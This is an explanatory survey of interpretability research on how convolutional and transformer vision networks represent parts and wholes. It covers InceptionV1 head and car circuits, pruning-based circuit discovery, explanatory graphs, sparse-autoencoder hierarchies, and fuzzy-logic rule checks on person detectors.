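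The same example shows how multiplied weights can mislead. The left-pointing snout has a weight of 1 to the left pathway and −1 to the right pathway, so its combined weight to the head unit is 0. Yet the snout alone raises the head signal from 0 to 1.

The merging step also depends on position. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that the weights flip between the left-facing and right-facing inputs. The region where a head excites the merged unit extends from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, so the snouts meet at the same point. The merged unit therefore responds whichever way the dog is facing, but its response still depends somewhat on layout.

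Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the network had learned to separate the two cases. They point out that it could have used an easier solution, detecting a "jumble" of eyes, fur and snout without much regard to where each one was. The separation is fairly good evidence that the network responds to how the parts they name are arranged, though those parts again do not include ears.

### Necks, companions and car windows

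Other InceptionV1 units respond to a head together with a neck. Their weights favour a head only on the correct side, so a unit for animals facing right responds to a head to the right of the neck. Olah's talk also reports that when the researchers tested this reading by removing the right-facing unit, the network misclassified animals facing right.

Weights of the same form can connect things that are not parts of each other. InceptionV1 has two mirrored units that detect a human beside an animal. Human detectors excite each unit on the side where it detects the human and inhibit it on the other side, while dog detectors mostly do the reverse. The network has learned where people stand relative to dogs, as it has with heads and necks, so a grid of weights alone can't show that one thing is part of another.

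The car unit in a middle layer, mixed4c, is closer to a textbook case of a whole and its parts. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) recount in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* that the three units with the largest weights to it respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. The weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Voss and colleagues generated a small image for each position to show what the weights there jointly favour, and together the images also showed windows above wheels. They caution that such images can't represent a position where the unit responds to several very different things.

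### A car signal stored in dog units

The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of keeping it in another car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest that it saves units for more important tasks, and that later layers can still separate the signals as long as dogs and cars don't appear together.

A made-up case with two units shows how this can work. Suppose that unit A responds to dogs facing left, unit B responds to dogs facing right, and a car activates both. The next layer can recover three signals:

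dog facing left = max(0, A − B)

dog facing right = max(0, B − A)

car = max(0, A + B − 1)

If only A is active, the result is a dog facing left. If both are fully active, the result is a car and no dog. Two units can therefore carry three signals, but two dogs facing opposite ways in the same place would register as a car.

A polysemantic unit can also make a weight misleading. In the example, A has a positive weight to the car signal, so a researcher who had labelled A "left-facing dog" from its usual behaviour would conclude that dogs count as evidence for cars. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the same obstacle in language models.

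Sparse autoencoders, which learn large dictionaries of features, partly solve this problem. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the network's early layers. The autoencoders split some polysemantic units into more consistent features and revealed curve detectors that were missing from the set of single units researchers had already studied. Researchers who examined only the weights between single units would have missed any relation involving those features. They may also miss relations between ears and heads in deeper layers.

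### How much the weight readings establish

The strongest support for reading weights comes from work on curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves, then built a network by hand on the same principles. Its curve detectors behaved much like InceptionV1's over a range of sizes and orientations. According to Olah's talk, the reconstruction covered hundreds of units in five layers. A handmade head detector that behaved like InceptionV1's would be much better evidence than a few grids that look right.

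There is less evidence for heads. Olah and colleagues presented the circuits in *Zoom In* as illustrations, not as a random sample. In the essay on mirrored features, they say they picked some of the colour and curve units because their circuits were simple. Other head units may have weights that match anatomy less closely.

They also mention more direct routes by which parts of a head influence the later head detectors, bypassing the left and right pathways. They don't report how much of the head signal takes each route. If most of it takes the direct routes, the left and right pathways may matter little for most photographs.

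Voss and colleagues also usually examined only the largest weights, and did not know how much of the explanation lay in the many small ones. Five hundred inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 and a signal of 1, add 5 to a unit's sum, while one input with a weight of 0.9 and the same signal adds 0.9. The effects of the small weights may also largely cancel out, but a diagram that omits them can't show whether they do.

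Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. The share they understood in the later layers, where the dog-head and car units are, must therefore have been below 30 per cent.

Olah and colleagues described their evidence from other networks as anecdotal. They found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. These features are simple, so finding them in several networks gives little reason to expect the same dog-head circuit in a ResNet.

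### Measuring which connections matter

The InceptionV1 work explained a car unit by three of its inputs and ignored the rest. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) questioned what justifies this and developed a way to test it. They set whole grids of weights to zero, without retraining the network, and checked how closely a filter's responses to 2,000 photographs still followed the original ones. They tested 60 randomly chosen filters in each of several networks, including AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18.

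They tried several scores for choosing which grids to keep, all of which took into account each grid's estimated effect on the target filter. Choosing by any of these scores preserved the filter's responses better than keeping the grids with the largest weights. A large weight has little effect if its input is usually small. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a signal of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.3 on a signal of 2 contributes 0.6.

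Filters varied greatly in how many connections they needed. One filter in AlexNet's third layer kept a similar pattern of responses when Hamblin and colleagues reduced its 12,864 grids of weights to 13. The reduced filter seemed mainly to detect a magenta dot to the right of centre, though the image that most strongly activated the original suggested something far more complex. Other filters deteriorated with much less pruning. A short list of parts may therefore explain some filters well and others badly.

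Hamblin and colleagues also analyzed a filter in AlexNet's fourth layer that detects concentric circles. They showed it quarter-circle arcs at different sizes and rotations, then kept only the connections behind its response to one arc. The reduced circuit still responded to that arc at other sizes, but not at other rotations. The circuits for two different arcs had an IoU below 0.1, measured over the grids they used, so the filter has largely separate connections for different parts of a circle. Right-angled corners inhibited the filter, which may help it tell circles from squares. The same method could be applied to a head detector, though arcs are much simpler than eyes or snouts.

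Hamblin and colleagues also used circuits to separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit. In an AlexNet trained to keep many weights near zero, one unit responded to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines, and they found a circuit for each. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer connections but diverged in later layers. When the researchers instead split the same images into two random groups, the resulting circuits were nearly identical, so the separation reflected the difference between terriers and cylinders.

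Rajaram and colleagues automated the search for InceptionV1's car circuit. They scored each pair of units in neighbouring layers by multiplying the earlier unit's activation by its estimated effect on the later one, averaged over 100 photographs of cars. The search found all four units in the circuit that Olah and colleagues had described, as well as car units they had missed in each of the three layers searched.

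They then retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and cut the connections from units chosen to represent one of the objects. Accuracy barely changed when they chose the units by the size of their weights or at random, but it changed a lot when they used the new score. This is a good reason not to trust a diagram of large weights by itself. It doesn't refute the circuits in *Zoom In*, because Olah and colleagues also examined what each unit responded to. Because the pictures paired whole objects, the experiment shows how the network combines two objects and doesn't test how it relates a part to its whole.

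Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, measured circuits for entire categories in AlexNet. A median of 5 per cent of connections was enough to keep 85 per cent of a category unit's original accuracy. Accuracy often rose at first as they removed connections, peaking at a median of 188 per cent of the original with about 13 per cent of connections left. They suspect that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between pathways. A circuit that outperforms the full network may contain the important connections, but it does not faithfully reproduce how the network works.

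Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, allowed a smaller loss of accuracy and removed only about half of the connections, which lowered average accuracy from 52.3 to 47.5 per cent. Some categories had quite distinct circuits, but most pairs of circuits overlapped heavily, so many of the connections used for one category are also used for others. Neither study identified which of the remaining connections carry signals for parts.

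More recent methods cover newer ConvNets but don't test relations between named parts. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) extracts circuits from VGG19, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and MobileNetV3, and infers what each unit represents from image patches that strongly activate it. Such patches can mislead, as the monarch butterfly unit showed. *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for circuits in ResNets for 100 random categories. It tests whether the network still names the category when every channel outside the circuit is set to zero, but a circuit could pass this test by detecting fur or grass.

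Much of the newest work has moved to transformers. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traces both their components and the connections between them. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) compares circuits made from two kinds of learned features. In CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, replacing sparse autoencoders with a related technique improved the circuits' faithfulness to the model by 24.4 per cent on average. So the circuit researchers find depends partly on how they define its features.

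### Two networks that draw the same skull

Looking inside a network is difficult, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about inferring its structure from what it does instead. The paper compares two networks that draw practically the same picture of a skull, rather than ConvNets that recognize things. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Repeating this for every pixel draws the picture, and researchers can draw the activations of any hidden unit in the same way.

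One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked from a set of 15 and software bred new networks from their choices. Kumar and colleagues built the other with an equivalent arrangement of units, but started from random weights and used gradient descent, the usual training method, to train it to reproduce the skull.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network produces irregular patterns for 12 layers, and the picture becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can alter the height of the mouth or make one eye wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorts the skull in ways with no obvious meaning.

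Two small formulas show how identical pictures can come from different structures. Let bump(z) = max(0, 1 − |z|), which makes a spot centred on zero. To draw eyes at −2 and 2 on a horizontal line, a network could compute either

bump(|x| − 2) or bump(x − 2) + bump(x + 2).

The two formulas give the same result for every x. But changing the 2 in the single-bump formula to 3 moves both eyes outwards, while changing one of the 2s in the other formula moves only one eye. So only the single-bump formula represents the eyes as a symmetric pair, although both formulas draw them symmetrically.

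The trained network may be just as orderly, but in combinations of units rather than single units. Kumar and colleagues examined one alternative set of combinations and also changed many weights at once in random directions, and they still found disorder. They chose the paper's examples of weight changes to show each network at its best, but they published the full set. They analysed only three Picbreeder images in depth, and each network had only one picture to learn. They acknowledge that training one network on many skulls might make it represent symmetry in a more unified way.

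Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, repeated the comparison with a picture of a butterfly. They also trained a network with an added penalty for activations that were hard for a second network to compress and reconstruct. The internal patterns became visibly more regular, while the butterfly stayed nearly the same, so gradient descent can produce more orderly structure if the training rewards it. Two of the researchers also worked on the skull study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

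The skull networks give the same output for every possible input, yet they relate the eyes to the face in different ways. Researchers can test a photograph classifier on only a tiny share of possible images, so its success at recognizing dogs is even weaker evidence about whether it builds heads from ears and snouts.

ConvNets aren't necessarily as disordered as the trained skull network. They learn from varied photographs, and they apply each filter at every position, so they don't need a separate snout detector for each part of the image. InceptionV1's dog-head circuit has some of the duplication that Kumar and colleagues criticize, since it handles left-facing and right-facing heads separately, but its two pathways mirror each other and then merge. An ordinary convolutional layer doesn't automatically mirror its filters, so a network that distinguishes left-facing from right-facing heads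 needs a detector for each.

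## What part relations appear when they are extracted automatically?

The researchers who examined the dog-head and car circuits by hand knew roughly what they were looking for. Other methods draw a graph of a network's features without anyone specifying which ones should connect. These graphs include links that people would expect, such as from bird parts to birds, but also links from tree branches to birds. The links do not distinguish an object's parts from things that tend to appear beside it, and some of the tidiest structure in the graphs comes from how researchers build them.

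### Splitting a filter into part patterns

A single filter may respond to both the head and the neck of a horse. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) introduces a graph to separate such responses. Each node is a part pattern, meaning a group of responses from one filter that tend to occur in a certain place relative to other patterns. Each edge joins a node to one in the next layer up and records the usual offset between them. In one illustration, a horse's ear and face can appear anywhere in the picture, as long as they occur together and keep roughly the same spacing.

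The method assumes that if a peak in a feature map marks a real part, other filters will respond to neighbouring parts at stable distances from it. It treats peaks without these responses as noise or texture.

Zhang and colleagues fit the graph from the network's top layer downwards, using a version of expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between assigning data to groups and adjusting the groups. Every filter gets a fixed number of nodes, which start at random positions. In each of 20 rounds, the algorithm divides the filter's activation among its nodes according to how close it falls to each node's expected position. A dummy node absorbs activation that fits none of them. The algorithm then moves each node's usual position towards the activation it received, and chooses the 15 nodes in the layer above that best predict where that activation occurs. If all 15 are equally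 reliable,

expected position = usual position + average shift of the 15 linked nodes,

where a node's shift is its distance from its own usual position in that photograph.

To find a pattern in a new photograph, the method multiplies the filter's activation at each point by a factor that shrinks with distance from the expected position, then picks the point with the highest product. Suppose an ear pattern usually sits 40 pixels from the left edge, and the linked nodes have shifted 10 pixels to the right on average. The expected position is then 50. If the filter has a peak of 0.6 at 52 and a peak of 1.0 at 80, and positions typically vary by 10 pixels, the products are about 0.59 and 0.01, so the method picks the weaker peak, which is closer to the expected position.

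This step separates heads from necks, but it also makes the extracted parts look well arranged. If someone edited the photograph to put the ear at 80, the step could still select a weak response near 50. The graph therefore can't show whether the network itself is sensitive to a misplaced ear.

The researchers also fixed the numbers of nodes and links in advance. For VGG-16, they used four layers of 512 filters each, with 40 nodes per filter in the lower two layers and 20 in the upper two, for a total of about 61,000 nodes. Every node below the top layer got 15 links, regardless of how many relations the network had for that pattern.

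Before fitting a graph, they retrained the network to tell one kind of animal from background, using photographs cropped to the animal. The top layer has no layer above it, so the expected position of each of its nodes is a fixed place in the crop. Some of the regularity in the graph may therefore come from how the photographs were cropped, as with the torso scores in AlexNet.

### Stable positions and labelled heads

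If a node always marks the same part, its distance from other parts of the animal should not vary much. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, tested this on photographs of birds. For each node, they measured how much its distances from the labelled head, back and tail varied across the 20 photographs where it scored highest. In VGG-16, the average variation was 0.064 of the image's diagonal for nodes and 0.140 for the strongest responses of raw filters, or about 20 and 44 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The figures for ResNet-50 were 0.085 and 0.133.

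This comparison favours the graph in two ways. The method chooses positions partly because they are stable relative to other patterns, so it should do well on a measure of stability. The selection was also much stricter for nodes, because the researchers compared the best 500 of tens of thousands of nodes with the 500 most active of VGG-16's 4,224 filters. But nodes were also more consistent than raw filters when people counted how many of the strongest detections showed the same part.

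A test on labelled heads gives better evidence that the patterns are useful. For each kind of animal, Zhang and colleagues labelled the head in three images, used those labels to select relevant nodes, and looked for heads in other images. The table compares their results with those of the best rival method. The rival methods all had the same three labels, and they included Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector. The table shows the scaled distance between the predicted and labelled centres of the head, so lower is better.

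| Test images | Distance, graph | Distance, best rival | IoU at least 0.5, graph | IoU at least 0.5, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.086 | 0.233 | not given | not given |
| Six kinds of animal, PASCAL-Part | 0.177 | 0.244 | 20.3% | 15.5% |
| 30 kinds of animal, ImageNet | 0.125 | 0.184 | 39.1% | 31.9% |

The graph finds the centre of a head fairly well but usually fails the intersection-over-union (IoU) test, partly because the method doesn't estimate the size of each head. The results support the claim that the network's activations contain enough information to find heads after three examples. They do not test any edge in the graph, such as one between a face and an ear.

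The edges are weaker evidence because the method fits them to feature maps without using the weights between layers. Real ears and faces appear together in a stable relative position, so the method could even connect an ear filter in one network to a face filter in another, although no signal can pass between them.

The edges also don't necessarily link a part to its whole. An ear pattern in one layer and a neck pattern in the next could meet the requirements for an edge, though an ear is not part of a neck. Zhang and colleagues suggest that patterns in lower layers can be seen as components of those above, but they describe the graph as only a rough representation of the network's knowledge and say that textures are still hard to separate from parts.

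### Finding patterns beneath a labelled head

The head test relied on a method from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2016). A person labels a part, such as the head, in 3 to 12 images, and the method searches VGG-16 for patterns that help to locate it. It arranges these patterns in an And-Or graph, where an "or" node represents a choice among alternatives and an "and" node represents a combination of components.

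A sheep's head, for example, is an "or" node with several templates, such as a black head from the front and a white head from the side. Each template is an "and" node that combines many patterns. Each pattern is another "or" node, which chooses one unit from a small area of a feature map so that the pattern can move a little. Leaving out some terms for position, the score is

head = max over templates of ( sum over patterns of ( max over units of the unit's score ) ).

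The method gives priority to patterns that respond strongly in many images, stay close to their usual position and lie near the head. The patterns must also predict the head's position well in the labelled images.

With three labelled heads per kind of animal, the predicted centre of the head fell inside the true box 73.0 per cent of the time on PASCAL-Part, compared with 35.3 per cent for the best competing method. With twelve, the figure rose only to 75.1 per cent. The small gain suggests that the labels mostly picked out information the network already had.

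The patterns beneath the head in these graphs are less like a human list of parts. Each template has about 4,600 patterns on average. Some correspond to a piece of the head, such as a corner of the nose, and others to its surroundings, such as the neck. A neck is good evidence for where the head is, so a method that selects patterns as evidence is likely to include it. A person defines the whole by labelling the head, but the method does not require the patterns beneath it to be parts of the head.

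The later explanatory graph showed that patterns can be found without part labels. On ImageNet animals, patterns found without labels and then matched to three labelled heads gave an average distance of 0.125, compared with 0.134 for patterns found using the labels.

### Links between concepts in different layers

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis introduced a graph whose edges come from the network's own computation. They criticized the explanatory graph for treating each filter as a set of object parts, ignoring concepts that share channels, and lacking meaningful edge weights.

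The method builds a separate graph for each image category. It divides every photograph in the category into regions with similar activations, starting in the deepest layer and splitting the regions further in earlier ones. It then blanks out everything around each region, runs the result through the network and clusters the resulting activations. The centre of each cluster is a node, which people interpret by looking at sample regions. A node can use all the channels in a layer, so a concept doesn't need its own filter.

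To measure a link from an earlier concept to a later one, such as from wheel to truck, the method trains a concept probe to tell wheel regions from random images. The probe's weights give a direction in the earlier layer's activations. For each truck region, the method calculates whether a tiny step in that direction in the earlier layer would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the truck cluster. The link's weight is the share of truck regions for which the step would have this effect.

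This is closer to a test of dependence than co-activation is, because two unconnected networks would have no such link. But the link's weight records only how often the step raises the signal for the whole, not by how much. The invented head unit, for example, gives the eye a weight of 0.9 and the ear a weight of 0.1. Whenever the head signal is above zero, slightly strengthening either part raises it, so both parts would get a link of weight 1. The measure also covers only tiny changes, so it can't show what would happen if the ear vanished.

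Kowal and colleagues tested whether the concepts affect the network's output. For 50 ImageNet categories, they weakened one randomly chosen concept in each of four layers, and accuracy fell faster than when they weakened random directions. In VGG-16 and in a transformer, concepts with stronger paths to a category also tended to produce higher scores for it when the network received only the image regions containing those concepts.

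### Wheels on roads and birds on branches

Some of the links match what people would expect. In InceptionV1's graph for "jay", middle-layer concepts for bird parts feed two concepts in a later layer, one for blue jays and one for other jays. In VGG-16's graph for "tow truck", a wheel concept in the eighth layer feeds a concept in the ninth that Kowal and colleagues call "wheel on the road".

The other inputs to these concepts are more surprising. The concept of a wheel on the road also draws on asphalt, which isn't part of a truck, and the bird concepts draw on a tree branch and background. The background concepts in the same layer draw only on other background concepts.

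These links may correctly describe the networks. Jays perch on branches, so a branch is evidence for a jay, and training only on labels doesn't teach a network to ignore it. But the link from a branch to a jay has the same form as a link from a part to its whole, as was also true of InceptionV1's weights for people beside animals.

Background takes up a large share of some graphs. In the last two layers of ResNet-50's graph for tow trucks, more than half of the concepts mainly show the surroundings, while the graph for MViT, a transformer, has only one such concept. In three networks examined at every layer, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, about 30 to 40 per cent of the way through. Across the networks tested, the number fell to about two by the last layer, typically one for the object and one for the background. Separate parts are therefore easier to find in the middle layers,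 though the counts also depend on how the researchers cluster the regions and discard noisy clusters.

Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to examine a photograph of a tricycle that a ResNet-50 had mislabelled as a rickshaw. The regions showing the wheel and handlebars were closest to concepts from the tricycle graph, but those showing the folding hood and the background were closest to rickshaw concepts. The network may have recognized some of the tricycle's parts correctly and still given more weight to the hood. This is only one photograph, and the researchers did not report testing whether removing the hood changed the label.

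### Hierarchies from sparse autoencoders

More recent graphs use the features of sparse autoencoders, mostly trained on transformers. Grandien and colleagues compared six types of autoencoder on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4, a model that handles both images and text. Each autoencoder had about 6,100 features, and the researchers counted at most 64 of them as active at a time.

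The researchers judge a link partly by its activation-implication score, P(parent active | child active). For most of the autoencoders, they also used a version of this probability to build the graph, joining two features only if the value was at least 0.9, so high implication scores in the graph largely result from how they built it. When they joined features by another measure of similarity, the scores were substantially lower.

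They then simplified the graph by removing small isolated groups and features with very many children. They also removed direct links that a longer path made redundant. For example, if the graph linked dog to head and head to ear, this step would delete any direct link from dog to ear, so two features can be related even if the graph has no direct link between them.

The graphs for CLIP differed greatly between autoencoders:

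| Autoencoder | Features in the graph | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 80 |
| Trained to work at several levels of sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Trained to work with smaller and larger dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Built with a fixed two-level hierarchy | 6,137 | 0 |
| Trained to explain an image one feature at a time | 0 | 0 |

All of these autoencoders processed the same CLIP representations, so the differences between the graphs come from the autoencoders. The imposed structure is particularly clear in the version with a built-in hierarchy, where parents and children were active together by design, but many of the children had no clear meaning. One parent, for example, represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no obvious connection to either.

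The autoencoder trained at several levels of sparsity gave more sensible results. Under "birds" it placed several kinds of bird, including chickens, with roosters, hens and eggs beneath them. It also placed angels there, perhaps because of their wings. Another parent grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which share the word "pool" in the captions CLIP learned from. Grandien and colleagues also found groups that seemed to reflect chance co-occurrence, such as moons and plants beneath birds flying against the sky.

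### When a specific feature silences a general one

Co-activation can also miss a relation when a specific feature takes over the role of a general one, so that the general feature no longer activates. This is called feature absorption, and training an autoencoder favors it because it leaves one fewer feature active.

Suppose a network represents a head as h and adds e when an ear is visible, so a head with an ear is h + e. An autoencoder could learn one feature for h and another for e, and would then need both to represent a head with an ear. It could also learn one feature for h and another for h + e, and would then need only the second.

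| Photograph | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Head without a visible ear | head | head |
| Head with an ear | head and ear | ear only |

If 800 photographs show a head and 600 of them also show an ear, P(head active | ear active) is 1 when the autoencoder has separate head and ear features, and 0 when the ear feature absorbs the head signal h. The network's activations are the same in both cases and include h in all 800 photographs. With absorption, a researcher who looked only at the autoencoder's features could conclude that the network had one signal for heads without ears and an unrelated signal for ears.

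Grandien and colleagues also describe a softer form of absorption, in which both features are active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. They found it in a substantial number of parent–child groups for every autoencoder whose graph they could analyse, although on average the strengths of parent and child rose together. Training at several levels of sparsity made parents and children more likely to be active together but did not remove the soft form. Because the 0.9 threshold excludes pairs with strong absorption, the finished graphs can't show how many relations are missing for that reason.

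### From "kind of" to "part of"

Grandien and colleagues designed their tests for hierarchies that run from general to specific, but the tests of how often parent and child are active together also apply to parts, in both directions. Absorption can affect both general-to-specific and part-whole relations, because it depends on which features occur together, not why.

Two other tests would be misleading here, because a sound part hierarchy could score badly on both. Grandien and colleagues expect a child feature to be more specific than its parent, and they measure specificity by how similar the images that activate each feature are. Roosters form a narrower group than birds, but ears needn't form a narrower group than heads. They also expect the children of one parent to resemble each other, as roosters and hens do, but an ear and a snout belong to the same head without looking alike.

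Grandien and colleagues also expect the parent to be at least as strongly active as the child on average. For parts, whether this holds depends on what the photograph shows. A tight crop of an ear should produce strong evidence for an ear and perhaps weaker evidence for a head. They note a similar exception for eggs, where a model can have higher confidence that an image shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. This example also shows that their parent-child links can be loose, since an egg is neither a kind of chicken nor, once laid, part of one.

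The CLIP and DINOv2 features come from one representation of each whole image, so they have no location. An ear feature and a head feature could both be active because the picture has a dog's ear on one side and a person's head on the other. Identifying an ear as part of a particular head requires features tied to places in the image.

### Features with holes

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with features tied to places, in DINOv2. An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes each of the model's image patches separately. Shuffling the patches would not change its training score, so training does not favor features that cover a whole region over features that cover scattered pieces. As a result, a feature that seems to detect an object is often inactive on some of the object's patches.

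A part relation can go undetected if the feature for the whole is inactive on even a small area. Suppose a dog's head covers 20 patches and its ear covers two of them. A head feature that is active on only the other 18 still has a high IoU with the head, 0.9. But if an ear feature is active on exactly the two missing patches, P(head active | ear active) is 0 when measured over patches, even though it is 1 when measured over whole images.

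Mencattini and colleagues proposed an autoencoder that splits each patch's features into two groups. Training encourages one group to agree with neighbouring patches, while the other represents local details such as edges and small objects. They compared it with a standard autoencoder on photographs with labelled regions. For each labelled concept, they took the feature that detected it best and expressed its accuracy as a percentage of a trained linear probe's accuracy. The average was 57.5% for the standard autoencoder and 65.4% for theirs. They also measured whether patches in the same region had more similar features than equally distant patches in different regions. On this measure, the standard autoencoder scored 15.5 and theirs scored 25.9.

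The new autoencoder reproduces DINOv2's activations less accurately than the standard one, especially in fine spatial detail. The share of variation it explained was lower by 0.11 for the coarsest patterns and 0.37 for the finest. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts mostly do not depend on fine patterns. That seems reasonable for their examples of grass, ceilings and staircases, but less so for an ear, which may cover only a patch or two. Encouraging neighbouring patches to agree could fill the hole in the head feature, or it could blur the ear into the head.

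## Do a network's detections obey written rules about parts?

When graphs are extracted automatically, people must decide which links describe parts. Researchers can also start with a relation that people expect, such as "arms belong to people", and measure how often a network's detections break it. Two object detectors obey this rule at almost every pixel, and short rules about faces match other networks' outputs on more than 99 per cent of test images. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem, because most pixels can hardly break the rule about arms, and any accurate description of a face will match an accurate network's outputs.

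### Scoring a rule at every pixel

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested two object detectors, Mask R-CNN built on a ResNet-50 and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Object detectors draw a box around each object and name it. Both had learned to detect people from a large collection of labelled photographs, but neither labels body parts, so the researchers trained concept probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles on the detectors' internal activations, leaving the detectors unchanged. Each probe outputs a number between 0 and 1 at every position in the image.

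Their main rule is that a body part belongs to a person. In ordinary logic, "if a then b" is false only when a is true and b is false. But the outputs of a network are degrees of confidence, so Schwalbe and colleagues used fuzzy logic, in which truth can take any value from 0 to 1. In one version, "not a" is 1 − a and "x or y" is x + y − xy. "If a then b" means "not a, or b", so its truth value is

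(1 − a) + b − (1 − a)b = 1 − a + ab.

Here, a is the confidence that the pixel shows any of the five body parts. If the arm probe gives 0.75, the wrist probe 0.2 and the others 0, then a = 0.75 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.8. The value of b is the score of the person box that covers the pixel, or 0 if there is no such box. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Pixel | Body part (a) | Person (b) | 1 − a + ab | min(1, b/a) |
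|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm of a detected person | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Arm with almost no person | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.125 |
| Torso of a detected person | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.998 | 1 |
| Background | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

The last column shows another standard definition of "if a then b". Under this definition, a trace of background noise counts as the worst possible violation. Definitions of this kind produced many false alarms in preliminary tests, so the researchers used 1 − a + ab and similar formulas instead.

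The researchers also compared these fuzzy formulas with ordinary logic, which first rounds every confidence to true or false. The fuzzy formulas were slightly better at finding errors, and clearly better when the researchers had not tuned the alarm threshold.

The rule defines "belongs to" loosely. In the main tests, a body part belongs to a person if its pixel lies inside a box labelled "person", whether or not it is part of that person. One person's arm inside a neighbour's box therefore satisfies the rule, as does the arm of a doll in a child's lap.

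### Why almost every pixel passes

The score 1 − a + ab averaged 0.992 for Mask R-CNN and 0.982 for EfficientDet over the test photographs. These scores are weak evidence by themselves that the networks obey the rules, because most pixels don't show an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle. If a is close to 0, the score is close to 1 whatever b is.

Suppose a photograph of 400 by 400 pixels shows one person, whom the detector misses almost entirely. The arm covers 1,600 pixels, or 1 per cent of the picture, and each of them scores 0.28. If every other pixel scores 1, the average is

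0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.28 = 0.993.

A photograph in which the detector misses the only person can therefore score slightly above Mask R-CNN's average. Faint noise can affect the score more than such a miss. If the probes gave 0.02 at every pixel of an empty landscape, the landscape's average would be 0.98, although nothing had gone wrong.

A network with no signal for body parts would get a perfect score of 1, because *a* would always be 0. A detector that drew a person box around every photograph with full confidence would also score 1.

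Mask R-CNN scored 0.992 and EfficientDet 0.982, and EfficientDet did worse under every version of the rule that the researchers tried. Mask R-CNN's higher score may come from being better at finding people rather than from relating arms to people more closely. When the researchers turned the boxes into regions, its person regions had an IoU of 0.810 with the correct ones, compared with 0.684 for EfficientDet.

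One could instead weight each pixel by its body-part signal and calculate

sum of ab / sum of a,

the share of the body-part signal that falls on detected people. If a is 0 outside the arm, the photograph with the missed person gets 0.1 instead of 0.993. This is a fuzzy version of P(parent active | child active), measured at each pixel.

Schwalbe and colleagues made a similar correction when choosing photographs to inspect. They ignored pixels that came within 0.001 of satisfying the rule perfectly, then picked the photographs whose remaining pixels satisfied it least on average. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person when something in front of them split the body into pieces. It also seemed to confuse the features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden.

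*When Rule Violations Are Rare* (2026) avoids averaging by defining an image as anomalous if it breaks even one rule, however many others it satisfies. The paper applies this definition to rules about objects in photographs, videos and computer-generated scenes.

### Missed people and people who aren't there

Violations can be more informative than compliance. If the arm probe correctly reports an arm but the detector reports no person, the network has a signal for the arm, but that signal was not enough, at least in that photograph, to make it detect the person.

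Schwalbe and colleagues used rule violations as an alarm for people the network had missed. They counted a photograph as faulty if missed people covered at least half of any 33-by-33-pixel window, about the size of a typical head. For EfficientDet, one setting of the alarm caught at least 98 per cent of faulty photographs, and at least 60 per cent of its alarms were correct. With a stricter setting, at least 95 per cent of alarms were correct, but the lower bound on the share of faulty photographs caught was only about a tenth.

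They conclude that this one rule exposed most of EfficientDet's errors and a smaller but considerable number of Mask R-CNN's. They give no single percentage, because the share depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. When a faulty photograph and a sound one are picked at random, the faulty one has the higher alarm score about 70 per cent of the time for EfficientDet and 63 per cent for Mask R-CNN. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the rule is a fairly weak alarm for whole photographs. It did better on individual pixels, with 85 per cent for EfficientDet and 83 per cent for Mask R-CNN. It cannot flag a missed torso, because none of the probes detects torsos.

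The reverse rule is that a person should have a body part, so a predicted person passes if any of the five parts appears inside its box. The researchers used this rule to find boxes that the detector had drawn where there was nobody. The alarm ranked false boxes above genuine ones 98.5 per cent of the time for EfficientDet and 93 per cent for Mask R-CNN.

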